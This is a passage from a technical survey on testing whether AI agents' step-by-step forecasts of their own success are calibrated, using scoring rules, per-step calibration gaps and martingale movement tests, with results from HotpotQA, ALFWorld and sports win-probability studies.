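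Rindt and colleagues (2022) proved that a censored version of the log score is strictly proper for survival times. A run that ends is scored by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to it ending at that step, and a censored run by the logarithm of the probability that it would still be going after the last observed step. In the deadline example, a success at step 3 scores $\log(0.96^2 \times 0.04) \approx -3.30$, and a run that an outage stops after step 20 scores $\log(0.96^{20}) \approx -0.82$. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate $q_Z$ or any weights. But the forecaster has to give a probability for every possible ending time, so the score works for a fitted hazard model but not for an agent that states only a single chance of success.

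## Checking calibration at each point of a run

A proper score shows which forecaster did better, but not whether its forecasts were too high or too low, or at which steps. An evaluator can find out both by checking calibration separately at different points of the run. A single calibration figure for all checkpoints can be perfect even when the forecasts are miscalibrated at every checkpoint.

Pooled forecasts can look calibrated even when they are too high at one point in a run and too low at another. Suppose another forecaster in the worked example gives a forecast of 0.57 at checkpoint 1, stays at 0.57 if the interim test passes, and drops to 0.3 if it fails. Over 100 runs, it makes 150 forecasts of 0.57. Of these, 100 are at checkpoint 1, where 50 of the runs go on to succeed, and 50 are after a passed test, where 35 do. So 85 of the 150 forecasts, or 57%, belong to successful runs.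 The forecasts of 0.3 also match the success rate, so the pooled forecasts look calibrated. But the forecaster is 7 points too high at checkpoint 1 and 13 points too low after a passed test.

### Calibration error by step

Lin and colleagues call the pooled figure the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*, or TC-ECE. The evaluator collects the forecasts from all checkpoints of all runs and sorts them into groups of similar value, such as ten groups of width 0.1. If group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ forecasts, with an average forecast of $\bar F_m$, and a share $\bar y_m$ of them belongs to successful runs, then

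$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar F_m - \bar y_m\right|.$$

This is the ordinary expected calibration error with every checkpoint counted as a separate forecast. Long runs therefore count for more. Lin and colleagues also report a version that weights every run equally.

The evaluator can keep errors at different steps from canceling by computing the same quantity separately for each step $t$, then reporting the average over steps and the worst step's value. The worst step's value is never smaller than the pooled value, because pooling can only cancel errors. The average over steps can be smaller than the pooled value if one step has many badly calibrated forecasts and several others have only a few, well-calibrated ones. For the extra forecaster above, the pooled error is 0 and the error at each checkpoint is 0.07.

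None of these figures gives the direction of the error. For that, Lin and colleagues use the *signed gap*,

$$g(t) = \bar F_t - \bar y_t,$$

which is the average forecast at step $t$ minus the success rate of the runs that reached step $t$. A positive gap means overconfidence. The extra forecaster has a gap of +0.07 at checkpoint 1 and −0.07 at checkpoint 2.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the signed gap at a single checkpoint, so an evaluator needs the calibration error as well. The overreacting forecaster is 0.2 too high after a passed test and 0.2 too low after a failed one, so its signed gap at checkpoint 2 is zero, while its calibration error there is 0.2.

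### Why the worst step looks worse than it is

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a calibration error above zero in a finite sample, because the observed success rate differs from the true one by chance. If it correctly forecasts 0.5, its average error will be about 0.02 at a step with 300 runs and about 0.10 at a step with 15. Splitting the forecasts into groups increases the error from chance, since each group has fewer runs. Late steps have few runs, and the step with the largest error tends to be one where chance made the error large.

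Lin and colleagues leave out steps with fewer than 30 forecasts and compare the rest with a simulation. They simulate a forecaster that is calibrated at every step, with the same number of forecasts at each step and the same groups as the real agent, and compute the ratio of its worst-step error to its pooled error. In 20,000 simulations based on their first experiment, the median ratio was 2.2, and 95% of the ratios fell between 1.1 and 5.0. The real agent's worst-step error was 0.289 and its pooled error was 0.125, a ratio of 2.3. This ratio is typical of a calibrated forecaster, so it is not evidence that the agent's calibration changed during the run.

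The signed gap shows that it did change. Chance pushes the signed gap up as often as down, so small groups make it noisy but don't inflate it. An evaluator can therefore still report it for the late steps that the 30-forecast limit excludes. To compute confidence intervals, Lin and colleagues resample whole runs rather than steps and refit any recalibration map in each resample. This roughly doubled the width of some intervals.

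### Six steps on HotpotQA

That first experiment gave an agent running Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, 300 HotpotQA questions with a limit of six steps. The agent stated its chance of getting the final answer right at every step, which produced 954 forecasts. The last column of the table shows the gap after isotonic recalibration with a single map for all steps.

| Step | Average forecast | Success rate | Signed gap | Gap after recalibration |
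|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 | +0.414 |

The agent was underconfident at the start of a run and overconfident at the end. The gap (average forecast minus success rate) rose by 0.38 from the first two steps to the last three (95% interval 0.25 to 0.51). Across all 954 forecasts, these errors almost cancel, so the average gap is about +0.01. The pooled calibration error is larger, at 0.125, because it adds up the errors in different groups of forecasts without their signs, but it doesn't show how the gap changes during a run.

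The drift up to step 3 can't come only from easy questions dropping out. The 256 runs that reached step 3 had an average forecast of 0.84 there. The same runs averaged at most 0.57 at step 1, because all 300 forecasts at that step add up to only 147. Since 68% of these runs succeeded, their average forecast went from at least 0.1 too low to 0.16 too high. After step 3, the average forecast fell but stayed above the success rate of the remaining runs.

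Recalibration reduced the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028, but it left the gap at steps 4 and 5 about the same and widened it at step 6. The recalibration map gives a forecast of 0.6 the same correction at step 1 as at step 6, and the early forecasts determined the correction because 855 of the 954 forecasts came from the first three steps. The worst-step check detected the remaining problem, with a worst-step error 9.3 times the pooled one, far outside the simulated range. A map that also takes the step number as an input could correct early and late forecasts differently, if enough runs reached the later steps to fit it.

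Lin and colleagues then gave the same 300 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered more of them correctly, 72% against 66%, but its pooled calibration error was twice as large, at 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by an average of 0.245 early in the run and 0.608 late, though the late figure comes from only 13 forecasts.

### Fifty steps on ALFWorld

HotpotQA runs are short, so Lin and colleagues repeated the measurement on ALFWorld, the simulated household, with a limit of 50 steps. Two small open-weight models each played 134 games several times.

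| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs analyzed | 512 | 416 |
| Success rate | 0.514 | 0.317 |
| Average length in steps | 33.5 | 38.3 |
| Signed gap, steps 1–10 | −0.117 | +0.301 |
| Signed gap, steps 41–50 | +0.420 | +0.832 |

Both models became much more overconfident as the runs went on. A gap of +0.832 means that Llama's late forecasts averaged at least 0.83, while at most 17% of the runs still going succeeded. (Llama has fewer runs because three batches of 32 were lost when the planning software that checked its moves took too long.)

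That planning software may also help explain late overconfidence. It computes how many moves an expert would need to finish from any position, so a step that increases this number is an error. The first error came about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's. In runs with an error, Qwen later got back to its earlier distance from the goal 60% of the time but succeeded only 10% of the time. For Llama the figures were 63% and 8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents usually repaired the damage but ran out of steps, a failure that a forecast based only on the state of the work will miss. Hard games may also account for some of the low success rate, because they produce more errors.

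Late in the run, Qwen's forecast of eventual success was 0.42 too high, but its stated confidence that its latest step was correct was 0.31 too low. An evaluator therefore can't infer the calibration of one from the calibration of the other.

### A forecaster that knows only the step number

Part of a forecast's accuracy may come only from knowing how long the run has lasted. To measure that part, Lin and colleagues use their regression on the step number alone as a forecaster. The table pools all steps and compares the regression's forecasts with the agents' stated forecasts before and after isotonic recalibration.

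| Task and model | Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Stated | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| | Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| | Step number only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
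| | Recalibrated | <0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| | Step number only | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number predicted outcomes better than the stated forecasts on all three measures for both models, by margins far too large to be due to chance. The step number is informative there because failing runs usually continue to the limit. On HotpotQA, two thirds of the runs took exactly three steps, and the step number was little help in predicting the outcome until step 4. The stated forecasts ranked runs slightly better and had a slightly worse Brier score, but neither difference was statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for making twelve comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose runs were even shorter, the step number ranked runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). Gemini's stated forecasts ranked them significantly better, but their calibration error was more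 than 0.2 higher than the step number's.

Some signals partly reflect how many steps the agent has taken. For example, the product of the agent's confidence in each step so far can only fall as the run continues. On ALFWorld, this product had an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen, close to the step number's 0.755, while the stated forecast of success had only 0.53.

The same effect may explain why Llama's forecasts rank runs worse than chance. Its average forecast was at most 0.62 over the first ten steps and at least 0.83 over the last ten, when nearly all the remaining runs were failing. Forecasts that rise like this will score below chance in a pooled AUROC even if the agent can tell good runs from bad ones at any given step, so we can't tell from Llama's pooled AUROC of 0.293 whether it could. Lin and colleagues warn that a monitor relying on Llama's forecasts would do worse than one ignoring them,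 which is true if the monitor compares forecasts from different steps.

A stricter test compares attempts at the same task at the same step, so it measures only the ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one. It requires several attempts at each task with different outcomes. Hathidara had only one recorded attempt per task, and instead subtracted from each forecast the part that step number and output length could predict. This lowered the AUROC of an agent trained to forecast its success from 0.68 to 0.63 on ALFWorld, from 0.72 to 0.68 on TextWorld (a set of text adventure games), and from 0.85 to 0.81 on WebShop. Most of the agent's ability to rank runs therefore didn't come from step number and output length, even though a regression on those two variables ranked runs better than the agent did on ALFWorld and TextWorld.

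### Splitting the Brier score at each step

The recalibrated Llama forecasts have the lowest calibration error in the table but contain almost no information, because the isotonic map collapsed them to nearly a single value, about 0.11. That value matches the 11% of forecasts that came from successful runs. Although 32% of runs succeeded, failed runs last longer and so produce more forecasts. A constant forecast of 0.11 has a Brier score of 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.098, the same as the recalibrated forecasts.

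The Brier score equals reliability (the penalty for miscalibration) minus resolution plus uncertainty. Uncertainty, the score of the best constant forecast, is 0.098 here. Llama's original forecasts scored 0.595, so their reliability term exceeded their resolution by 0.497. After recalibration, both terms are about zero. The step-number forecaster scored 0.089, which is below 0.098, so its forecasts must have some resolution.

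The evaluator can apply the same split at each step:

$$\text{Brier}_t = \text{reliability}_t - \text{resolution}_t + \bar y_t(1-\bar y_t).$$

Splitting the forecasts by step removes the advantage of knowing the step number. At any single step, the step-number forecaster gives every run the same forecast, so its resolution is zero. Any genuine resolution at that step must come from something else, such as the difficulty of the task or what has happened in the run.

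The last term, uncertainty, changes during the run. On HotpotQA it is 0.225 at step 1 and 0.115 at step 6, because nearly all runs that reach step 6 fail. A forecaster can therefore have a better Brier score at step 6 than at step 1 without having learned anything.

The reliability term can't be smaller than the square of the signed gap, $g(t)^2$. At step 6 on HotpotQA, miscalibration adds at least 0.10 to the Brier score, nearly as much as the uncertainty term. In Llama's last ten steps on ALFWorld, it adds at least 0.69 on average. This minimum is useful late in a run, when too few runs remain to sort into groups. Small groups also inflate resolution, because their success rates differ by chance. A few wide groups are therefore safer than ten narrow ones.

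Here is the split for the four forecasters of the worked example at checkpoint 2:

| Forecaster | Signed gap | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Timid | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Overreacting | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

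The overreacting and stuck forecasters have the same Brier score, but the overreacting one loses 0.04 through miscalibration and the stuck one loses 0.04 through lack of resolution. If calibration error were the only score, the stuck forecaster would tie with the truthful one.

Calibration error can also stay the same when forecasts lose information within a group. Raghu and colleagues consider replacing a truthful forecaster's forecasts in each group with the group's average. The calibration error is zero before and after, even though the new forecasts no longer distinguish a run with a 0.61 chance of success from one with a 0.69 chance. The Brier score, computed from the individual forecasts, gets worse.

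### Calibration surfaces for basketball games

Sports broadcasters also publish running forecasts, and their games provide much more data. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (Yeh, Rice and Dubin, 2020) examines the chance of a home win that ESPN displayed throughout 1,213 games in the 2018–19 season.

At each moment of game time, Yeh and colleagues rank the forecasts and divide them into ten equal groups. Groups with fixed boundaries would work badly because most forecasts are near 0 or 1 by the end of a game. They compare the median forecast in each group with the share of home wins and put a confidence interval around that share. Joining the upper ends of the intervals across forecasts and times gives one surface, and joining the lower ends gives another. The forecasts pass if the plane on which forecast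 equals frequency lies between the two surfaces. Because surfaces are hard to read, they also plot how close the plane comes to leaving the space between them at each moment.

ESPN's forecasts passed the calibration check for nearly the whole game. Forecasts above 99.5% or below 0.5%, which the method handles separately, were also about right. The home team won 553 of the 555 games in which its forecast chance of winning rose above 99.5% at some point. But a constant forecast of 59.3%, the home teams' historical win rate, also passed. A model that used only the score difference and ignored home advantage failed early in the game and improved toward the end, which a single figure for the whole game could have hidden.

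Yeh and colleagues measure skill by comparing two forecasters' Brier scores at each moment of a game. They also test the whole game at once by adding up the squared differences between those scores, so that an early advantage can't cancel a late disadvantage. ESPN clearly beat the weaker models but not a logistic regression on the current score difference and the teams' relative strength, which had slightly better Brier scores until the last moments. The regression wasn't fully independent of ESPN, because it took relative strength from ESPN's own pregame forecast. But the comparison does show that ESPN's model added little after tip-off beyond what the score difference already provided.

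The comparison has the same purpose as the step-number forecaster for agents, but basketball forecasts are easier to evaluate. Yeh and colleagues leave out overtime, so every game has the same length and provides data at every moment. Their 1,213 games give about 121 in each of the ten groups, and a group's success rate, if near one half, has an interval of about ±0.12. With 300 agent runs, the interval would be about ±0.23 at step 1 and wider at every later step that fewer runs reach. In simulated seasons, their test distinguished the correct model from one that ignored team strength 38% of the time with 100 games and 98% of the time with 500. An evaluator with a few hundred runs should probably report the signed gap at each step and use calibration surfaces only for larger collections.

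### Do other agents drift the same way?

Lin and colleagues found late overconfidence in all four of their combinations of model and task, but other studies found the opposite trend. In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, the signed gap for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from +0.31 a quarter of the way through to −0.10 at three quarters. In *Last Step Matters*, five open-weight models answered hard research questions. Their average confidence fell from 77% at the halfway point to 65% at the end, while 31% of the runs succeeded.

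Part of this disagreement comes from how time is measured. Both of those studies measure it as a share of the run's final length, which keeps every run in the sample at every point. The success rate therefore stays constant, and any fall in the average forecast reduces overconfidence. If time is measured by step number, finished runs drop out, and the success rate of the remaining runs can fall faster than the forecasts. An agent could then lower its forecast in every run and still become more overconfident. But how time is measured can't explain all of the disagreement, because the HotpotQA agent raised its forecasts in the same runs between steps 1 and 3.

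Comparing the signed gap with the calibration error shows whether the forecasts err in the same direction in every group. In *Last Step Matters*, the two are equal, at 0.46 halfway through and 0.34 at the end, so the forecasts were too high, or exactly right, in every group. For Claude at the halfway point, the gap was 0.10 but the calibration error was 0.19, so some groups were too high and others too low, though with only 100 runs some of that difference is chance. Lowering all forecasts by the same amount would therefore help Claude's forecasts less than those in *Last Step Matters*.

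Resolution and calibration can change at different points in a run. In *Last Step Matters*, AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through the research tasks and 0.85 at the end. Forecasts by GLM-4.7, one of the five models, had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.72 at intermediate points in a command-line environment, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 on the research tasks. The paper suggests that commands change the system permanently, so early mistakes are harder to recover from than a failed search.

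The models Lin and colleagues tested are a weak guide to current agents. The 50-step results come from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and the only frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took fewer than three steps per question on average. Studies of other recent models mostly collect a forecast before or after the work. In *AgentTime (2026)*, coding agents predicted their own scores on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark graded by hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was also consistently too optimistic, and predicted scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50. But Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. These are predictions of scores rather than probabilities of success, but they show that not all newer models are overconfident.

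*Blind Spots (2026)* asked models for their chance of success on command-line tasks before they took any action. All of them were overconfident on both benchmarks. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, by 13 and 15 points, and Qwen3.5-9B the most, by 38 and 41 points. On the harder benchmark, the models' forecasts fell by less than their success rates did. Over its first ten steps on ALFWorld, however, Qwen3.5-9B was 12 points underconfident. Lin and colleagues suggest that the sign of the early gap depends on the model rather than the task, but this model's early error changed sign between tasks. The task may not be the only cause, because the prompts and the exact point at which the model was asked also differed. A correction fitted on one kind of task could still make the forecasts worse on another.

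## Testing whether forecasts move as the evidence warrants

Calibration checks compare forecasts with outcomes. Comparing successive forecasts within a run can reveal errors that those checks miss. By the martingale property from the first section, a good forecaster can't predict the direction of its next revision, though it may know that a large one is coming, for instance because a test is about to run.

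### Movement and uncertainty reduction

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the rule into a test that compares two quantities. The *movement* in a run is the sum of its squared revisions, $(F_{t+1}-F_t)^2$. The *uncertainty* of a forecast is $F(1-F)$, which is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and zero for a forecast of 0 or 1. *Uncertainty reduction* is the total fall in uncertainty over the run. If the forecasts have the martingale property, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average.

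The proof starts with the difference between the two at a single step, which simplifies to

$$(F_{t+1}-F_t)^2 - \big[F_t(1-F_t) - F_{t+1}(1-F_{t+1})\big] = (2F_t-1)(F_t-F_{t+1}).$$

At step $t$, the first factor on the right is already fixed. The second factor averages zero, because the expected next forecast equals the current one. The difference therefore averages zero at every step, and so does its sum over a run. Augenblick and Rabin call this difference *excess movement*.

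The evaluator should add the outcome to the end of each run as a last forecast of 0 or 1. Uncertainty then always ends at zero, so expected total movement equals the uncertainty of the first forecast, $F_1(1-F_1)$, no matter how much the forecaster learns along the way or when it learns it. For the four forecasters of the worked example, who all start at 0.5, it should be 0.25:

| Forecaster | Movement at the interim test | Movement at the outcome | Total movement | Fall in Brier score between checkpoints |
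|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Overreacting | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Timid | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The overreacting forecaster fails the movement test by moving too much, and the timid one fails by moving too little. The stuck forecaster passes even though it ignores the interim test, because the movement test detects wrong reactions to information but not forecasts that leave information out.

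The last column helps reveal when a forecaster has missed information. If the forecasts have the martingale property, the average squared revision between two checkpoints equals the fall in the Brier score. The truthful forecaster's average squared revision is 0.04, and its score improves by 0.04. The stuck forecaster's score doesn't improve, which shows that it learned nothing between the checkpoints. The overreacting forecaster's average squared revision is 0.16, but its score doesn't improve because its exaggeration cancels the value of the information.

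The test has to include the outcome here because excess movement is always zero at a step that starts from 0.5, where $2F_t-1$ is zero. At the interim test, the overreacting forecaster's movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.16, so the overreaction can't be detected until the outcomes are added. With outcomes included, its excess movement reaches twice its standard error after about 21 runs, and the timid forecaster's shortfall does so after about 84. Comparing their Brier scores with the truthful forecaster's took four times as many runs in each case, and the movement test doesn't need a truthful forecaster.

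Excess movement can come from overconfidence as well as overreaction. Suppose a forecaster says 0.9 throughout every run and half of the runs succeed. Its total movement averages 0.41, compared with the 0.09 expected from a first forecast of 0.9. All of the movement occurs at the outcome, so the excess reflects overconfidence. Since overconfidence is common among agents, an evaluator should report the excess during the run separately from the excess at the outcome.

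#### How much evidence the test needs

A single run can sometimes be enough to reject a forecaster for moving too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if the first forecast is 0.5 and the forecasts have the martingale property, total movement (the sum of the squared changes) exceeds 2.07 at most 5% of the time. Thirteen swings between 0.3 and 0.7 add up to more than that. A single run can't show that a forecaster moves too little, because correct forecasts sometimes barely move. If the only danger is one sudden fatal mistake, the correct forecast in a run without the mistake rises to 1 in tiny steps, and their squares add up to almost nothing.

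For many runs, the usual test is whether average excess movement differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only if total movement over all runs is at least 3, which takes about 12 runs that start at 0.5. The checkpoints can be few and irregular. If a forecast is missing, repeating the previous one is harmless for this test, because a forecaster with no new information would do the same.

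The movement test detects some errors better than others. In simulations with 100 sequences of forecasts, it detected a moderate overreaction 62% of the time. A test for correlation between successive revisions detected it 14% of the time, and a test of whether the average revision is zero detected it 3% of the time. But when the forecaster reacted correctly and started at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the average-revision test detected the error 52% of the time and the movement test detected it 6% of the time. The average revision takes almost no computation, so an evaluator should report it along with the movement test.

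#### Movement in human forecasts and markets

Augenblick and Rabin also report the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction, which should be 1. It was 1.20 for 3,408 volunteers who updated their forecasts of 291 world events between 2011 and 2014, so their forecasts moved 20% too much. Volunteers whose forecasts moved a lot in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half. Betting odds from about 286,000 sports events had a ratio of 1.05, or 1.01 without the smallest trades. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the test to a national survey of wage expectations and found a ratio of 5.18.

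A ratio near 1 can hide opposite errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment in which 500 people received signals of 16 different strengths. They overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, and the switch came at a signal that should move a forecast from 0.5 to 0.64. Sports betting and stock option prices showed a matching pattern, moving too much long before the outcome and too little shortly before it.

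A coding agent also gets both weak signals, such as a directory listing, and strong ones, such as a full test run. If it overreacts to listings and underreacts to tests, its forecasts' total movement could still be about right. The evaluator can check for this by computing excess movement separately for each type of event or each stage of the run.

### Regressing revisions on the current forecast

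A second test fits a straight line to the revisions:

$$F_{t+1}-F_t = a + b\,F_t + \text{error}.$$

If the forecasts have the martingale property, both $a$ and $b$ are zero. If $b$ is zero and $a$ isn't, all forecasts tend to drift in the same direction. A negative $b$ means high forecasts tend to fall and low ones to rise, as they do when earlier forecasts overreacted. A positive $b$ means high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further.

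In the worked example, the slope for the change from checkpoint 2 to the outcome is zero for the truthful forecaster. On average, the overreacting forecaster's forecasts of 0.9 fall by 0.2 and its forecasts of 0.1 rise by 0.2, so its slope is −0.5. The timid forecaster's forecasts of 0.6 rise by 0.1 on average and its forecasts of 0.4 fall by 0.1, so its slope is +1. The stuck forecaster has no slope because all of its forecasts are the same.

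The two tests are related. If the average revision is zero, the average excess movement per step equals $-2b$ times the variance of the current forecasts. For the overreacting forecaster, that is $-2 \times (-0.5) \times 0.16 = 0.16$, which matches its excess in the table above.

A positive slope can arise in two ways. The forecaster may have reacted too little to earlier evidence, like the timid one, so that later evidence keeps pushing its forecasts in the same direction. Or it may become more confident in its existing forecast without any new evidence. Comparing the forecasts with the outcome can distinguish the two cases. In the first, the later, more extreme forecasts are closer to the truth and the Brier score improves, while in the second it gets worse.

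The regression can include anything the forecaster already knew, such as the step number, whether the last command failed or how the forecast last changed. Including the last change helps catch an agent that raises its forecast too far after a passing test and lowers it one step later. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, recommend regressing revisions on several earlier forecasts, whose coefficients should all be zero. As with total scores, the evaluator should compute standard errors across runs or tasks, not across steps.

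### Three ways to get a false result

#### Noise in the stated numbers

If an agent could answer either 0.65 or 0.75 to the same question, its forecasts can change even when its evidence doesn't. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $2\sigma^2$ to the expected excess movement at every step. In a run with 50 forecasts and noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, this adds $50 \times 2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.25$, which doubles the expected movement of a run that starts at 0.5. Noise also makes the regression slope negative, since an accidentally high forecast tends to fall at the next step, so it looks like overreaction in both tests.

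The effect of rounding is less predictable. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 10% raised the ratio to 1.09 in one setting. Rounding to the nearest 5% gave ratios between 0.99 and 1.05, depending on how informative the signals were.

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested corrections for noise on a simulated perfect forecaster. With noise added to its forecasts, its slope was −0.035 and its excess movement was 0.024 per step. To correct the slope, they predicted each revision from the previous forecast instead of the current one, because the previous forecast's noise doesn't affect that revision. To correct the movement, they estimated the noise from how much successive revisions tended to cancel out. Both corrected results were indistinguishable from zero.

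The movement correction can hide a real fault, because an agent that overreacts at one step and recovers at the next produces revisions that cancel, as noise does. It seems safer to measure the noise directly by asking the agent for several forecasts from the same history. A user who acts on a single forecast is still exposed to its noise, so the uncorrected result is also worth reporting. Augenblick and Rabin similarly suggest that large random swings may be a fault worth detecting instead of removing.

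#### Dropping finished runs

Both tests require the evaluator to keep every finished run in the average at later steps, with its outcome of 0 or 1 as its forecast. In the earlier example with only a deadline, the correct forecast is 0.87 at the start and 0.64 at step 25 for runs still going. An evaluator who drops finished runs will therefore find a downward drift in perfect forecasts. With the finished runs included at 1, the average at step 25 is still 0.87.

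Checkpoints set at a fraction of the run's final length can also make perfect forecasts appear to drift, because that length depends on what happens after the checkpoint.

#### Assuming that calibrated forecasts must pass

Forecasts can be calibrated at every step and still have predictable revisions. If the worked example had a third checkpoint with no new evidence, a forgetful forecaster might return to 0.5 there. Its three forecasts in a run would be either 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, or 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. It would be calibrated at all three checkpoints, because half of all runs succeed. But every 0.7 would fall by 0.2 and every 0.3 would rise by 0.2, and its total movement would be 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.33 instead of 0.25.

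Augenblick and Rabin tested the win probabilities that the website Fangraphs published for 11,753 baseball games. The probabilities moved 7% less than they should have. The site's model bases each probability on how often teams won from similar situations in the past. The probabilities may move too little because the model ignores how the game reached its current situation. A model that ignores this history can be calibrated and still fail the test.

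An agent may lose early evidence when its history becomes too long for its memory and it continues from a summary. An evaluator can also cause this loss by showing one forecaster the full history and the next only the finished patch, as Kaddour and colleagues did.

In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) close this gap with a stricter definition of calibration. They call a sequence *auto-calibrated* if each forecast is correct given all the forecasts up to that point, and they prove that this holds exactly when the sequence, with the outcome added at the end, is a martingale. The forgetful forecaster fails this check at checkpoint 3 because 70% of the runs with forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 succeed, although the latest forecast is 0.5.

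### How many failed runs may once have looked safe

Even when an agent forecasts well, some of its failed runs should include a point at which it reported a 90% chance of success, and the martingale property limits how many runs should do so.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 runs succeed. If the forecasts are right, at least 90% of the runs whose forecast ever reaches 0.9 go on to succeed, so there are at least nine successes among them for every failure. With only 500 successes in total, at most 500/9, or about 56, of the 500 failed runs (11%) can have reached 0.9.

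In general, if a share $q_0$ of runs succeed, the share of failed runs that ever reached a forecast of $x$ is at most

$$\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\cdot\frac{1-x}{x}.$$

| Success rate | Ever reached 0.8 | Ever reached 0.9 | Ever reached 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 44% | 21% |

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, up to 44% of its failed runs can have had a forecast of at least 90% success at some point, even if the forecasts are perfect. A few failures after high forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are flawed. The same reasoning limits the share of successful runs that can ever have had a very low forecast, which matters for false alarms.

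In the worked example, the overreacting forecaster gives 0.9 to 15 of the 50 runs that fail, or 30%, far above the 11% limit for a forecast of 0.9. The truthful forecaster gives 0.7 to the same 15 runs, which is within the 43% limit for 0.7.

The forecasts in the coding study far exceed the limit. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting work averaged 99%, but it succeeded on 22% of tasks. Under the limit, at most 3% of its failed runs should ever have reached a forecast of 90%. Since the average was so high, at least four fifths of the failed runs must have started at 90% or above.

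#### Blown leads in professional sports

*The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) applies this idea to the win probabilities that ESPN publishes during games. In one example, a 2019 basketball game, the Chicago Bulls led the Los Angeles Lakers by 18 points and ESPN gave them a 96.9% chance of winning, but they lost. For any threshold $x$ at or above the favorite's starting probability, the chance that the eventual loser, whichever team that is, ever reaches a win probability of $x$ is at most $1/x - 1$. For 96.9% this is 3.2%, so such a loss is unusual in a single game but far from impossible in a season with more than a thousand games.

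They compared the loser's highest win probability in each game with this limit, using 1,848 American football games and 8,276 basketball games from the 2018 to 2024 seasons. If the forecasts were right, collapses beyond the limit's 5% threshold would occur in at most 5% of games. They occurred in 4.5% of football games and 6.3% of basketball games. The basketball excess was 1.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3).

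A simpler check in the same study uses the first time a team's win probability reached 95%. In basketball, ESPN's forecasts implied that teams at that point would lose 4.2% of the time, but they lost 6.5%. This check would suit agents well because it uses only one forecast per run, and the first crossing, unlike the highest forecast, can be identified when it happens.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner found a fault in forecasts that had passed Yeh and colleagues' calibration check for nearly the whole game. This may be partly because Pipping-Gamón and Wyner had almost seven times as many games. In their own calibration check on that larger sample, they also found errors late in games and at probabilities near 0 and 1. So they may not have learned anything from examining lost leads that a larger calibration check would have missed.

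The limit is exact only if the forecast moves continuously. An agent that forecasts at every step can still jump from 0.7 straight to success without reporting 0.9, which keeps the true share of lost leads below the limit. Infrequent forecasts can also miss the highest point of a run. Staying within the limit is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are right, although a violation is strong evidence of a fault.

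### Forecasts of a score, a cost or a finishing time

An agent may forecast a number instead of success or failure, such as its final score on a benchmark or the cost of the run. If it gives only an expected value, the evaluator can't tell whether the forecast moves too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be likely for a perfect forecaster if the possible outcomes are extreme enough. The evaluator therefore also needs to know how uncertain the agent is.

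Foster and Stine solve this by setting a threshold, such as a score of 50. If the agent gives a probability for each possible score, the evaluator can add up the probabilities of all scores below the threshold. Doing this for each forecast gives a sequence of probabilities of a single event, which they call a *threshold martingale*. All the tests above then apply, and several thresholds can cover different parts of the distribution.

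Foster and Stine also use a running total of movement so far plus remaining uncertainty:

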